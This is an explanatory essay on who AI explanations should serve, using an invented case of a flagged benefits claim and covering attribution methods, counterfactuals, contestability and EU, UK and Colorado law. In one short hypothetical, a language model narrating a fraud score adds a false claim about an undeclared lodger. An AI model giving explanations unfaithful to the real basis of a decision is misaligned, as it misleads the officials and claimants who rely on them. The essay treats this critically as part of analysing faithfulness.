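# AI explanations for the person who must answer for the decision

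## Who answers for an AI-assisted decision, and what counts as an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most of its work concerns machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past data and are often too complicated for anyone, even their makers, to understand by reading them. Lenders use such models to score applicants, hospitals to suggest diagnoses, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Usually a person still makes the decision, or at least signs off on it, and may later have to defend it to a customer, a patient or a judge. Whether explanations should be designed for that person is an open question, and it is hard to discuss without first settling who that person is and what counts as an explanation.

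The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the UK's academy of sciences, calls a system "interpretable" if people have some sense of how it works and "explainable" if a wider range of users can understand why it reached a conclusion. It also notes that writers use these words inconsistently. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 user studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* and found that researchers still used the words interchangeably, so a concrete case is easier to work with than the definitions.

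### A flagged claim

Suppose a city benefits office pays a household £1,100 a month toward rent and living costs. A fraud model scores every claim between 0 and 1, and the office treats any claim scoring 0.70 or more as probably fraudulent. This household's claim scores 0.82, and an officer has to decide whether to stop the payments. If she stops them, she signs the letter, and if the household appeals, she defends her decision at the hearing.

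The model is far simpler than a real one. It uses four facts: how far bank deposits exceed declared income, how often the household moved in the past year, whether its last income report was late, and how long it has been claiming. This household's deposits exceeded its declared income by £600 a month. It had moved twice, filed its report nine days late, and claimed for six years without trouble.

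The £600 comes from the claimant's sister and is her share of their father's care-home bill. The claimant passes it straight on to the care home, and under the office's rules it does not count as income, so the flag is wrong. The model has no field for where money comes from or where it goes, and the officer doesn't have that information when the file reaches her desk.

### Who is the user?

A software company developed the model. A clerk in the intake team operates it by typing in the claims and printing out the flags. The officer is the accountable decision-maker, the person who must justify the decision to others and bears the consequences if it is wrong. The household is the decision subject. A tribunal judge may review the decision on appeal, or an auditor may go through a year's worth of decisions.

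This way of dividing people up owes much to *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which argues that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not just whether it is. The paper lists creators, operators, decision-subjects and examiners, plus "executors", who make decisions informed by the system, and "data-subjects", whose personal records were used to train it (here, past claimants). One person can hold several of these roles at once.

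The term "end user" is therefore ambiguous. The clerk uses the software, but the officer, who may never open it and may see only a printout, appears at the hearing. In a smaller office one person would do both jobs and nobody would notice the ambiguity. In the scenarios that Tomsett and colleagues work through, the two roles are sometimes combined and sometimes separate. A judge setting bail may run the risk tool personally or leave that to court staff. At a lender, counter staff run the system and pass on the result, while the senior employees who set the lending rules count as the executors. The researchers disagreed among themselves about medical advice, where the doctor acts on the system's output and would have to answer for the treatment, but the patient makes the final choice.

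One party can also make a decision while another answers for it. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of workplace AI, defines authority by who issues the consequential decision, and accountability by who must justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences. Suppose the benefits office let the model stop payments automatically and left the officer to sign the letters. The officer would then be accountable for decisions that the system had the authority to make, a position the study calls "explainer-of-record".

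European law divides the roles differently again. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, distinguishes the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the "deployer", who uses it under its own authority. In the invented case, the deployer is the benefits office, not the clerk or the officer. The Act's "operator" is a broader term that includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so it does not mean the clerk at the keyboard.

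### The same flag, explained six ways

**Feature attribution.** This kind of explanation gives each input a share of the credit for the output. For the household it is a short sum:

0.10 (average claim) + 0.35 (deposits) + 0.25 (moves) + 0.17 (late report) − 0.05 (long history) = 0.82

SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, yields sums of this form. The 0.10 is the base value, the score one would expect knowing nothing about the claim. Each credit is the change in the expected score when one more fact comes in. The difficulty is that the size of the change can depend on which facts came in before it. In the invented model, deposits and moves interact:

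| Facts taken into account | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Deposits only | 0.30 |
| Moves only | 0.20 |
| Deposits and moves | 0.70 |

If the deposits are added first, they get 0.20 and the moves get 0.40. If the moves are added first, they get only 0.10 and the deposits get 0.50. SHAP averages over all orders, so the deposits get 0.35 and the moves 0.25. (The late report and the long history add the same amount in any order.) Each average is called a Shapley value, a term from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive division of credit meets three conditions: the credits add up to the actual score, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution. The number of combinations grows so quickly that, with more than a handful of inputs, software has to estimate the values.

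LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a similar list by testing many altered copies of the case. The software runs each copy through the model, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, balancing closeness to the model near the original case against keeping few terms. In the paper's illustration, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted toward a diagnosis of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The sum's weights describe the model only near that case, a property that Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. Unlike SHAP's credits, they need not add up to the model's score.

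A **counterfactual explanation** gives a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, without describing the model's internal workings. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. In the household's case, if the income report had arrived on time and everything else had stayed the same, the score would have been 0.64 and the office would not have flagged the claim. If the deposits had matched declared income instead, the score would have been 0.30. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change that flips the result, but they add that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the nearest one.

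An anchor is a **rule** that lists facts sufficient to keep the model's result the same, whereas a counterfactual gives a change that would flip it. For the household, the rule is that the model flags the claim if deposits exceed declared income by £500 or more, the household moved at least twice in the year, and its report was late. The rule omits the length of the claim because no value of it could bring the score below 0.70. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes software that starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It tests each candidate rule on altered cases that satisfy it, and stops once the tests give enough confidence that at least 95% of such cases get the same output as the original. That percentage is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the share of cases to which it applies. Among rules that are precise enough, the method favours the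 one with the greatest coverage. For one lending model, a credit score of 649 or lower was enough on its own for the output "bad loan".

All of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output by probing the model from outside or approximating it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes explanations that identify which attributes mattered from those that also show how the model used them. The SHAP sum is the first kind. The anchor and the counterfactual give some idea of where the boundary between flag and no flag lies.

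**Readable models.** The office could have bought a scorecard instead: 3 points for excess deposits, 2 for two or more moves, 2 for a late report, minus 1 for more than five years of claims, and a flag at 6. The household scores exactly 6, and the officer can check that by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents working models of this type, which serve as their own explanations. One is a list of three if-then rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of past offences. It looks like a rule of thumb, but a learning algorithm built it.

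**Self-explanation.** Suppose the office has no scoring model and instead gives the whole file to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model outputs "probable fraud". The officer asks for reasons, and the model replies: "Regular deposits well above declared income, together with frequent moves, suggest undeclared work." The model can also write its reasons before the verdict, as a chain of thought. In both cases, the same network generates the verdict and the explanation, and nothing in this arrangement guarantees that the factors that determined the verdict also shaped the explanation.

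**Narration of another system.** The office might keep its fraud model, run SHAP on the score, and have a language model turn the output into a paragraph for the letter: "We referred your claim mainly because deposits to your account were higher than the income you declared." *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) surveys uses of this kind. The paragraph looks just like a self-explanation, but the language model had no part in the score, and its only information about the score is what the office put in its prompt.

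### Faithfulness, contestability and actionability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what actually led the model to its output. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it similarly and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If an image model identifies cats by texture, an explanation that cites whiskers and a tail is plausible but unfaithful. This can happen when a separate text generator, trained on examples of explanations, narrates the model's decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that such a generator comes with no guarantee of faithfulness to the model it describes.

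Contestability is how far someone can challenge a decision with evidence and get it overturned if it is wrong. For the household, that means getting from the flag to the care-home invoices. No explanation can secure this alone. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats explanations only as "a basis" for contesting, since a challenge also needs, for example, legal safeguards. Where a human has the final say, the household has to find out both how the score was produced and how the officer interpreted it. In the scheme of *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), the strongest ground for overturning a decision is that it violates the decision-maker's own ethical principles, as when a university punishes an innocent student for cheating.

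An explanation is actionable if its reader can act on it and get the promised effect. Wachter and colleagues were thinking of the decision subject, who wants to know what to change to get a better result next time. If that change does lead to a different decision, it is called recourse. But the officer also reads the explanation, and she can act on it in other ways, such as asking for six months of bank statements before she signs.

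An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. Suppose the fraud model were a large neural network and the developer printed out all its weights. Sheh and Monteath allow that such a printout counts as an explanation taken from the system itself, though one too unwieldy to be useful on any real problem. It would be perfectly faithful, but nobody at the hearing could use it to dispute the decision or to act on it.

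Or suppose the narrating language model adds its own claim that the £600 looks like rent from an undeclared lodger. This is false as an account of the score, because the fraud model has no information about who sent the money. It also doesn't recommend anything. But the claim is specific enough for the household to answer it with the sister's transfers and the care home's invoices, and an officer who sees those has good reason to withdraw the letter.

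An explanation can be actionable without being accurate. Suppose the letter blames a missing signature page and promises that payments will resume once the household sends the whole income form again. The model never used the signature page, but the office logs the new form as on time. The late report disappears from the record, the score falls to 0.64, and payments resume. The advice worked, but not for the reason in the letter, and it gave the household no way to show that it had been honest all along.

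Mixed cases are more common than these pure ones. The counterfactual about the late report is true of the model, and the household can file on time next month. But it is less clear that the counterfactual gives any grounds for overturning this month's decision, because the report really was late.

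## Should the explanation be written for the person who answers for the decision?

The counterfactual about the late report may help the household next month, but it doesn't help the officer judge whether this month's claim is honest. Some researchers would design explanations for the people who, like her, make the decision and answer for it. Others would start with the needs of the household, which loses its rent money if she gets it wrong. Much earlier work avoids the choice by giving each reader a separate version.

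### What accountable workers ask for

Lee and colleagues, who coined the term "explainer-of-record", interviewed 16 workers in the United States. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five worked with software that scheduled shifts, allocated resources or guided hiring and marketing decisions. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, took place at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers compared who issued each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it went wrong.

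The doctors saw the AI as an "assistant". They kept the final say and wanted help checking its suggestions against their own judgment. One radiologist wanted bleed-detection software to warn when it might be less reliable because of the thickness or angle of the image slices, or because the data was unlike its training data. Several participants also wanted to see the alternatives the system had considered. Experts preferred brief signals, while less experienced doctors needed the reasoning spelled out.

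The bank employees worked with an "arbiter", automated underwriting software that approved or refused loans, and they had to tell customers the result. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one of them said. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologize. These workers wanted to be able to tell customers which factors led to a refusal and what changes might lead to a different result. Lee and colleagues call explanations that can be passed on in this way "relay-capable". In a design exercise with the same participants, the finance workers drafted explanations for the customer rather than for themselves.

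In the remaining workplaces, the AI was a "manager", meaning that staff had to follow its output unless they could justify doing otherwise. Workers there cared more about patterns than single outputs. One crew member at a chain wondered why the same colleague always worked at the bar, and explaining one day's rota wouldn't have answered that question.

The researchers call the bankers' predicament "accountability-authority asymmetry". The idea is persuasive, but the study's evidence for it comes mostly from five people in lending. Each of the three roles also corresponds mainly to one line of work, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the bankers wanted explanations they could relay to customers because software made the decisions or because lending involves talking to customers. The researchers also didn't interview customers, who might have found the relayed explanations useless.

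Still, the bankers' answers complicate the choice between writing for the officer and writing for the household, because the bankers are accountable for the decision, yet when asked what they needed, they described an explanation written for someone else.

### The explanation as a means of control

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues more directly for addressing the professional. On this view, the purpose of requiring AI to be explainable is to keep a human in control, able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output, so the explanation should go to the person using the system. If software finds a brain tumour and highlights the parts of the scan that counted most, the image will probably mean nothing to the patient, but the physician, who is responsible for the diagnosis, can compare it with medical practice. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns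 that a high debt-to-income ratio counted against them would need expertise to know whether the ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins accepts that decision subjects should sometimes get explanations too, for other purposes such as recourse.

In the benefits office, Robbins's "user" would have to be the officer. The clerk runs the software but can't overrule anything.

Robbins nevertheless doubts that a requirement for explainable AI makes sense. An explanation helps someone check a decision only if that person already knows which considerations are acceptable. The "catch" in the paper's title is Robbins's argument that if people know this, programmers could write those considerations into an ordinary rule-based program, and nobody would need machine learning.

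The second step seems too quick. An officer can recognise a bad reason when she sees one, such as a claimant's skin colour, without being able to write down in advance how much weight each good reason deserves. Machine learning can supply the weights. The first step is harder to dismiss, since an explanation is of little use to a reader who has no standard to judge it by.

Robbins concludes that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on the system that produces it. If a lender owes people reasons for refusing them, it shouldn't leave refusals to an opaque model. The lender can still use an opaque fraud detector to lock credit cards, because the customer can confirm the payment.

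*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) also argues that decision-makers need explanations, but mainly against philosophers who think a sufficiently accurate system needs none. London, for example, argued in 2019 that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones would leave some patients undiagnosed. Buijsman replies that the final decision affects patients and claimants, and its accuracy depends on what a person does with the system's output.

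Two of the studies that Buijsman cites show that people can rely on AI too little or too much. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. In the control group, people were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% after seeing the output of a system that was 86% accurate. They kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

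None of this proves that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in most experiments, and suggests that these methods fail to give people any real understanding of the system. That may be right, but it leaves the positive case resting on a few studies in which researchers built explanations specifically to make the system's answers easier to check. (Whether being accountable changes how people use explanations is a further empirical matter.)

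Buijsman's other argument concerns mistakes that come to light later. Someone who disputes the facts behind a decision needs to know what data went into it, while someone who disputes only the reasoning needs to know what that reasoning was. An institution can also better prevent a mistake from recurring if it knows why the mistake happened.

### The household's claim to an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that institutions owe explanations to people who can't reasonably avoid their power, such as benefits claimants. These people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, adjusting their behaviour to meet them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected. Vredenburgh argues that this interest grounds a right to explanation because it is weighty and widespread, opaque institutions threaten it, and explanations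 protect it better than the alternatives do without being too burdensome to provide.

One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none. All the applications involved personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have that kind of help, and if they were told only that they had scored "red", they wouldn't know what the test was a proxy for or whether it was a good one, so they would have little idea that there was anything to complain about.

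The explanation Vredenburgh has in mind consists of the rules in outline, the reasons for having or applying them, and general information about how people can satisfy them, rather than a record of how the model processed one case. An Australian system for detecting welfare debts shows how useful such an explanation can be. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so a seasonal worker who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to earn $500 every fortnight, including those when they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without learning anything more about how the system had handled their own case.

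The claimant in the invented household could do the same. If she learned from the letter that the office treats deposits above declared income as a sign of undeclared earnings, she could reply with the sister's transfers and the care home's invoices, without needing the SHAP sum.

Some rules are harder to state, and a simple version of a complicated rule may be too inaccurate to use. Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. So explaining a complicated decision to its subject also requires an intermediary, though one who can take the claimant's side. The officer who signed the letter would be an awkward choice for that job once the household appeals.

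*No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, disputes the right Vredenburgh defends. It argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even of a specific bureaucratic decision. Even if that is correct, Buijsman's first argument is unaffected, because it appeals to better decisions rather than to anyone's rights.

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) think that affected people need to know why an institution considers its system justified, as well as how the system works. By "justifications" they mean the goals, norms and values behind the system's use, which is broader than the grounds for one decision. Their example is software that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. They drafted one information sheet with arguments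 on both sides about whether misclassification could harm jobseekers, and another listing the ethical principles the agency had put forward. They propose that such sheets should set out values, include more than one point of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

Kolářová and Schmude's position paper doesn't test whether jobseekers would find the sheets useful. The principles sheet in particular could easily turn into public relations. Kolářová and Schmude recognize that a justification without factual explanations to back it up can satisfy its reader while the system discriminates. They want both justifications and factual explanations, which leaves open whether a sound justification could ever be enough by itself.

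All these positions allow for the other reader. Robbins would sometimes give decision subjects an explanation, Lee and colleagues' bankers wanted one for their customers, and Vredenburgh relies on professionals to interpret the rules. The main disagreement is over who can be expected to catch the mistake. Robbins relies on a trained person who checks the output, and Vredenburgh relies on the affected person, with help. In the benefits case, the officer has the training, but only the household knows about the sister. Even with a good explanation, the officer won't find the error unless it prompts her to ask where the money came from.

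### A version for each reader

If the officer and the household need different things, it seems natural to write two explanations. *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reviews many proposals for fitting explanations to different groups. Hind and colleagues (2019), for example, held that decision-makers need explanations that build trust and perhaps improve their future decisions, affected people need to know whether they were treated fairly, and developers need to know whether the system works as expected. Langer and colleagues (2021) listed 28 requirements and matched them to users, developers, regulators and affected parties. IBM has built a lending demonstration with separate screens for the bank customer, the loan officer and the data scientist.

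Hoffman and colleagues point out that much of this matching was speculative, so they interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They expected different roles to need different explanations, but found this was only partly true. People in different roles sometimes needed the same thing explained in the same way, and all but two participants had experience in more than one role. Participants also spoke more often about other people's need to understand the system than about their own. One data analyst, who sometimes had to explain results to a commander, disliked using tools they couldn't explain.

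We can learn little about benefits claimants from this sample of highly educated professionals, some of them former military. But it suggests that separate versions of an explanation for different job titles may be unnecessary. Such versions also carry a risk that the lists of requirements don't remove.

Suppose the benefits office gives the officer the SHAP sum, in which the deposits get the most credit, and sends the household the counterfactual about the late report. Both explanations are accurate about the model. But the household arrives at the hearing with an excuse for filing nine days late, and the officer is prepared to discuss bank deposits. The sister's transfers, which would settle the case, may never come up.

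It would be worse if only the officer's copy contained the false claim about an undeclared lodger, because the household can't refute a claim it hasn't seen.

A sensible precaution would be to draw both versions from one record and let the household see what the officer saw. The versions could differ in length and vocabulary, and the household's could add advice about next month, but both would give the same grounds for the decision. Those grounds could still be wrong, but the household, which has the missing fact, and the officer, who can change the decision, would at least be discussing the same thing.

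### Cover for a rubber stamp?

A less charitable view is that explanations for the person who signs help an office shift blame to her. The office buys a model, has an officer approve its output, and gives her a tidy paragraph explaining each decision. She approves nearly all of them. When one turns out to be wrong, the office can point to her signature and the explanation she was given.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several high-profile accidents with automated systems, along with the media coverage of them, and gives this sort of arrangement its name. In a moral crumple zone, people hold a human responsible who had only limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according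 to an account of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

The bankers Lee and colleagues studied come close to this. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance events or natural disasters and who, in the managers' professional judgment, deserved a different answer. The software gave the managers little opportunity to record such circumstances or change the result. A better explanation would have helped them defend more fluently refusals they thought were wrong. That would have benefited the bank, but it's hard to see how it would have helped the customer.

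Explanations don't create the problem, since the bankers had hardly any and were already taking the blame. Without an explanation, the officer's signature would still be on the letter, and she would find it harder to notice a mistake. But a smooth explanation may also make people more willing to accept a bad arrangement, and so help to keep it in place.

Lee and colleagues would therefore combine explanations that can be relayed with the power to add context to a case and correct it. The officer could then hold the file, ask for bank statements and reject the flag. The law has its own tests of whether a person's involvement is real, but formal power may also not be enough in practice. In the "manager" workplaces, staff could depart from the AI's recommendation, but a recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If the officer has to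 write a page to reject a flag and only tick a box to accept it, a ready-made explanation makes accepting even easier. An office that wanted a real check would ask for reasons whether the officer accepted or rejected the flag.

Buijsman would go further and keep the AI's output out of the final decision. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a sepsis system that suggests hypotheses and further tests but doesn't recommend a diagnosis, so clinicians can use the test results to explain their diagnosis. Buijsman also cites a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score high enough. The rest go to an employee, who assesses them without AI assistance and can explain any refusal. Under this approach, the benefits office would use its software only to select claims for review. The officer would not see a score. She would ask for bank statements and base her decision on the documents,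 and she would probably find the payments to the care home.

This is the best of the replies because it gives the officer reasons of her own to defend, but it has weaknesses. The officer would know that the software had picked out the household, just as the insurer's employee knows that the software declined to pay every claim on the desk. That could affect how she interprets an unexplained £600. The household might also reasonably ask why the office had picked it for review, and the officer's account of the bank statements wouldn't answer that.

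Even a conscientious officer with time and power will miss some faults, because she sees one file at a time. Kolářová and Schmude insist that institutions have the duty to ensure automated decisions are legitimate, since individual challenges can't resolve systemic problems. Vredenburgh's free experts would also help, because they hear from many people and can compare their cases. If the fraud model kept flagging people who handle money for elderly relatives, each officer might think her case was a one-off, while an adviser who had seen thirty would know something was wrong with the model.

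## What does the law require the accountable person to know and to say?

Legislators and courts haven't settled on one reader for explanations either. Some rules are meant to inform the decision subject, some to equip the person who oversees the system, and some to let a court review the decision later. The rules come from data protection law, product regulation and administrative law, and nobody designed them to fit together, so the benefits office could comply with one and still break another.

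### What can the decision subject ask for?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An explicit right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble, so scholars have argued at length over whether the right exists. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) recounts this debate.

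The EU's Court of Justice did much to settle the argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not. The explanation that might be enough is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues had proposed with the GDPR in mind.

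Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if the officer really decides. The household, or anyone in its position, may then lose its best claim to an explanation because a person signed the letter. The Court had already narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

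The United Kingdom has changed its version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, allow more automated decisions than before but require organisations to tell people about significant ones, hear their representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. A household's case falls under these articles if the officer signs whatever the model flags, but not if she studies the file and asks for bank statements. The household therefore has a stronger right to information when the officer does less, which gives the office an incentive to say she did more.

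Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a person made the final decision, so it avoids this problem. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The officer could write much of the explanation herself, since it concerns the decision as well as the model.

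Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute describes six types of explanation an organisation might give: the rationale for the decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the organisation has done about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's wider impact. The household would learn much about its own claim only from the rationale and data explanations. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows that an explanation can be the name of someone to contact as well as a technical account such as a SHAP sum.

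### Sample explanations in front of legal experts

State and colleagues asked GDPR experts whether existing explanation methods meet these standards. They designed their study before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. Of the roughly thirty experts they approached, nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

The experts played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that refuses credit to anyone whose risk score reaches 0.5. The scoring model, trained on German credit data, was right 81.5% of the time. Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the model as a whole, plus two of three explanations for a single customer: a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactuals from the program DICE, and a pair of rules from the program LORE, one giving the basis for the refusal and the other the conditions for a different result. The experts judged each explanation twice, once for a customer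 the bank had rightly refused and once for one it had wrongly refused.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Divided | Divided | No |
| Counterfactuals (DICE) | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
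| Rules (LORE) | 4 | Divided | No or undecided | Divided |

The counterfactuals did best for contesting a decision, which fits the Court's later judgment. But one expert thought they were "great to make a customer happy" and couldn't see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. A customer who learns that a smaller loan would have been approved still doesn't know whether the bank was allowed to consider the factors it used.

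Whether the refusal was correct made almost no difference to the experts. That is reasonable if they thought a customer should be able to check any decision, but it means we can't learn from the study which explanation is most likely to expose a mistake. Only four of the nine specialists saw the LORE rules. No bank customers took part, so the answers about the "average customer" are guesses, but customers may struggle with the charts, since several of the lawyers couldn't follow them.

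### What must the overseer know?

The AI Act addresses the officer more directly than the GDPR does. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and override it. These overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

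For the benefits officer, this should mean knowing how accurate the fraud model is and on what kinds of claims it does badly. It doesn't clearly entitle her to know why this claim scored 0.82. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", which falls short of requiring an explanation with each flag. (US law on medical software is closer to that, since one of the criteria that the Food and Drug Administration applies is whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.)

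The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, also gives providers and deployers more time to comply. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as deciding on benefits, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

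English public law already applies to the officer without mentioning AI. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords ruled against an education minister who had ordered a council to go ahead with reorganising its schools. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

For the flagged claim, the right question is whether the household has undeclared income. An officer who asks only whether the model flagged the claim has arguably not begun her inquiry. She could send one letter asking where the £600 came from. She might also need to ask how often such flags are wrong, since otherwise she can't sensibly decide how much weight to give the score. The duty to inquire is fairly weak, though, because courts generally let the authority decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no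 reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is more specific about what a reviewer needs. The law, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending or public benefits. After an adverse outcome, the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision, and access to the relevant primary evidence. They must not default to the system's output, and they must have enough information to understand its intended use, material limitations, the categories of data it uses and the principal factors behind it.

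The statute doesn't list those principal factors among the things the decision subject receives. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must send the subject a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. On request, the deployer must also supply details such as the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The Colorado legislature has in effect chosen the reviewer as the reader of the more technical explanation. However, the reviewer becomes involved only after someone has received an adverse decision and complained.

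The Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, address the original decision-maker's role. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, the rules apply a presumption when a system produced a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The output is then presumed to have materially influenced the result unless the employer proves otherwise. An employer who claims that the law doesn't apply because its recruiter looked at an AI score but made up her own mind would therefore have to prove that the score didn't materially influence the decision.

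In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't rebut it. Relevant factors include whether the person analysed substantial information besides the output and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so.

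The presumption was narrower in the August draft. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's summary, lists consistency between the output and the final outcome as one of the presumption's conditions. In the adopted text that Staney quotes, a decision that went against the output appears as evidence for the employer instead. Employers could exploit this by having managers occasionally overrule the system in minor cases.

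Business groups wanted a narrower rule. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the Attorney General to cut the presumption back to the statutory standard. The argument has some merit, since the statute requires both that the output was more than a trivial factor and that it affected the outcome, and the fact that a manager saw a score proves neither. But only the employer has evidence of how the manager used the score, so a rejected candidate couldn't show that it affected the outcome.

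California's privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. California's rules therefore don't apply to a business whose reviewer meets this test, whereas Colorado's law presumptively covers an employer whose reviewer has read the score.

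Staney quotes Colorado's rules as saying that AI "may not assist" in the human review that follows a complaint. The reviewer must understand the principal factors behind the output, but it's unclear whether reading a paragraph that a language model wrote from a list of SHAP values counts as assistance.

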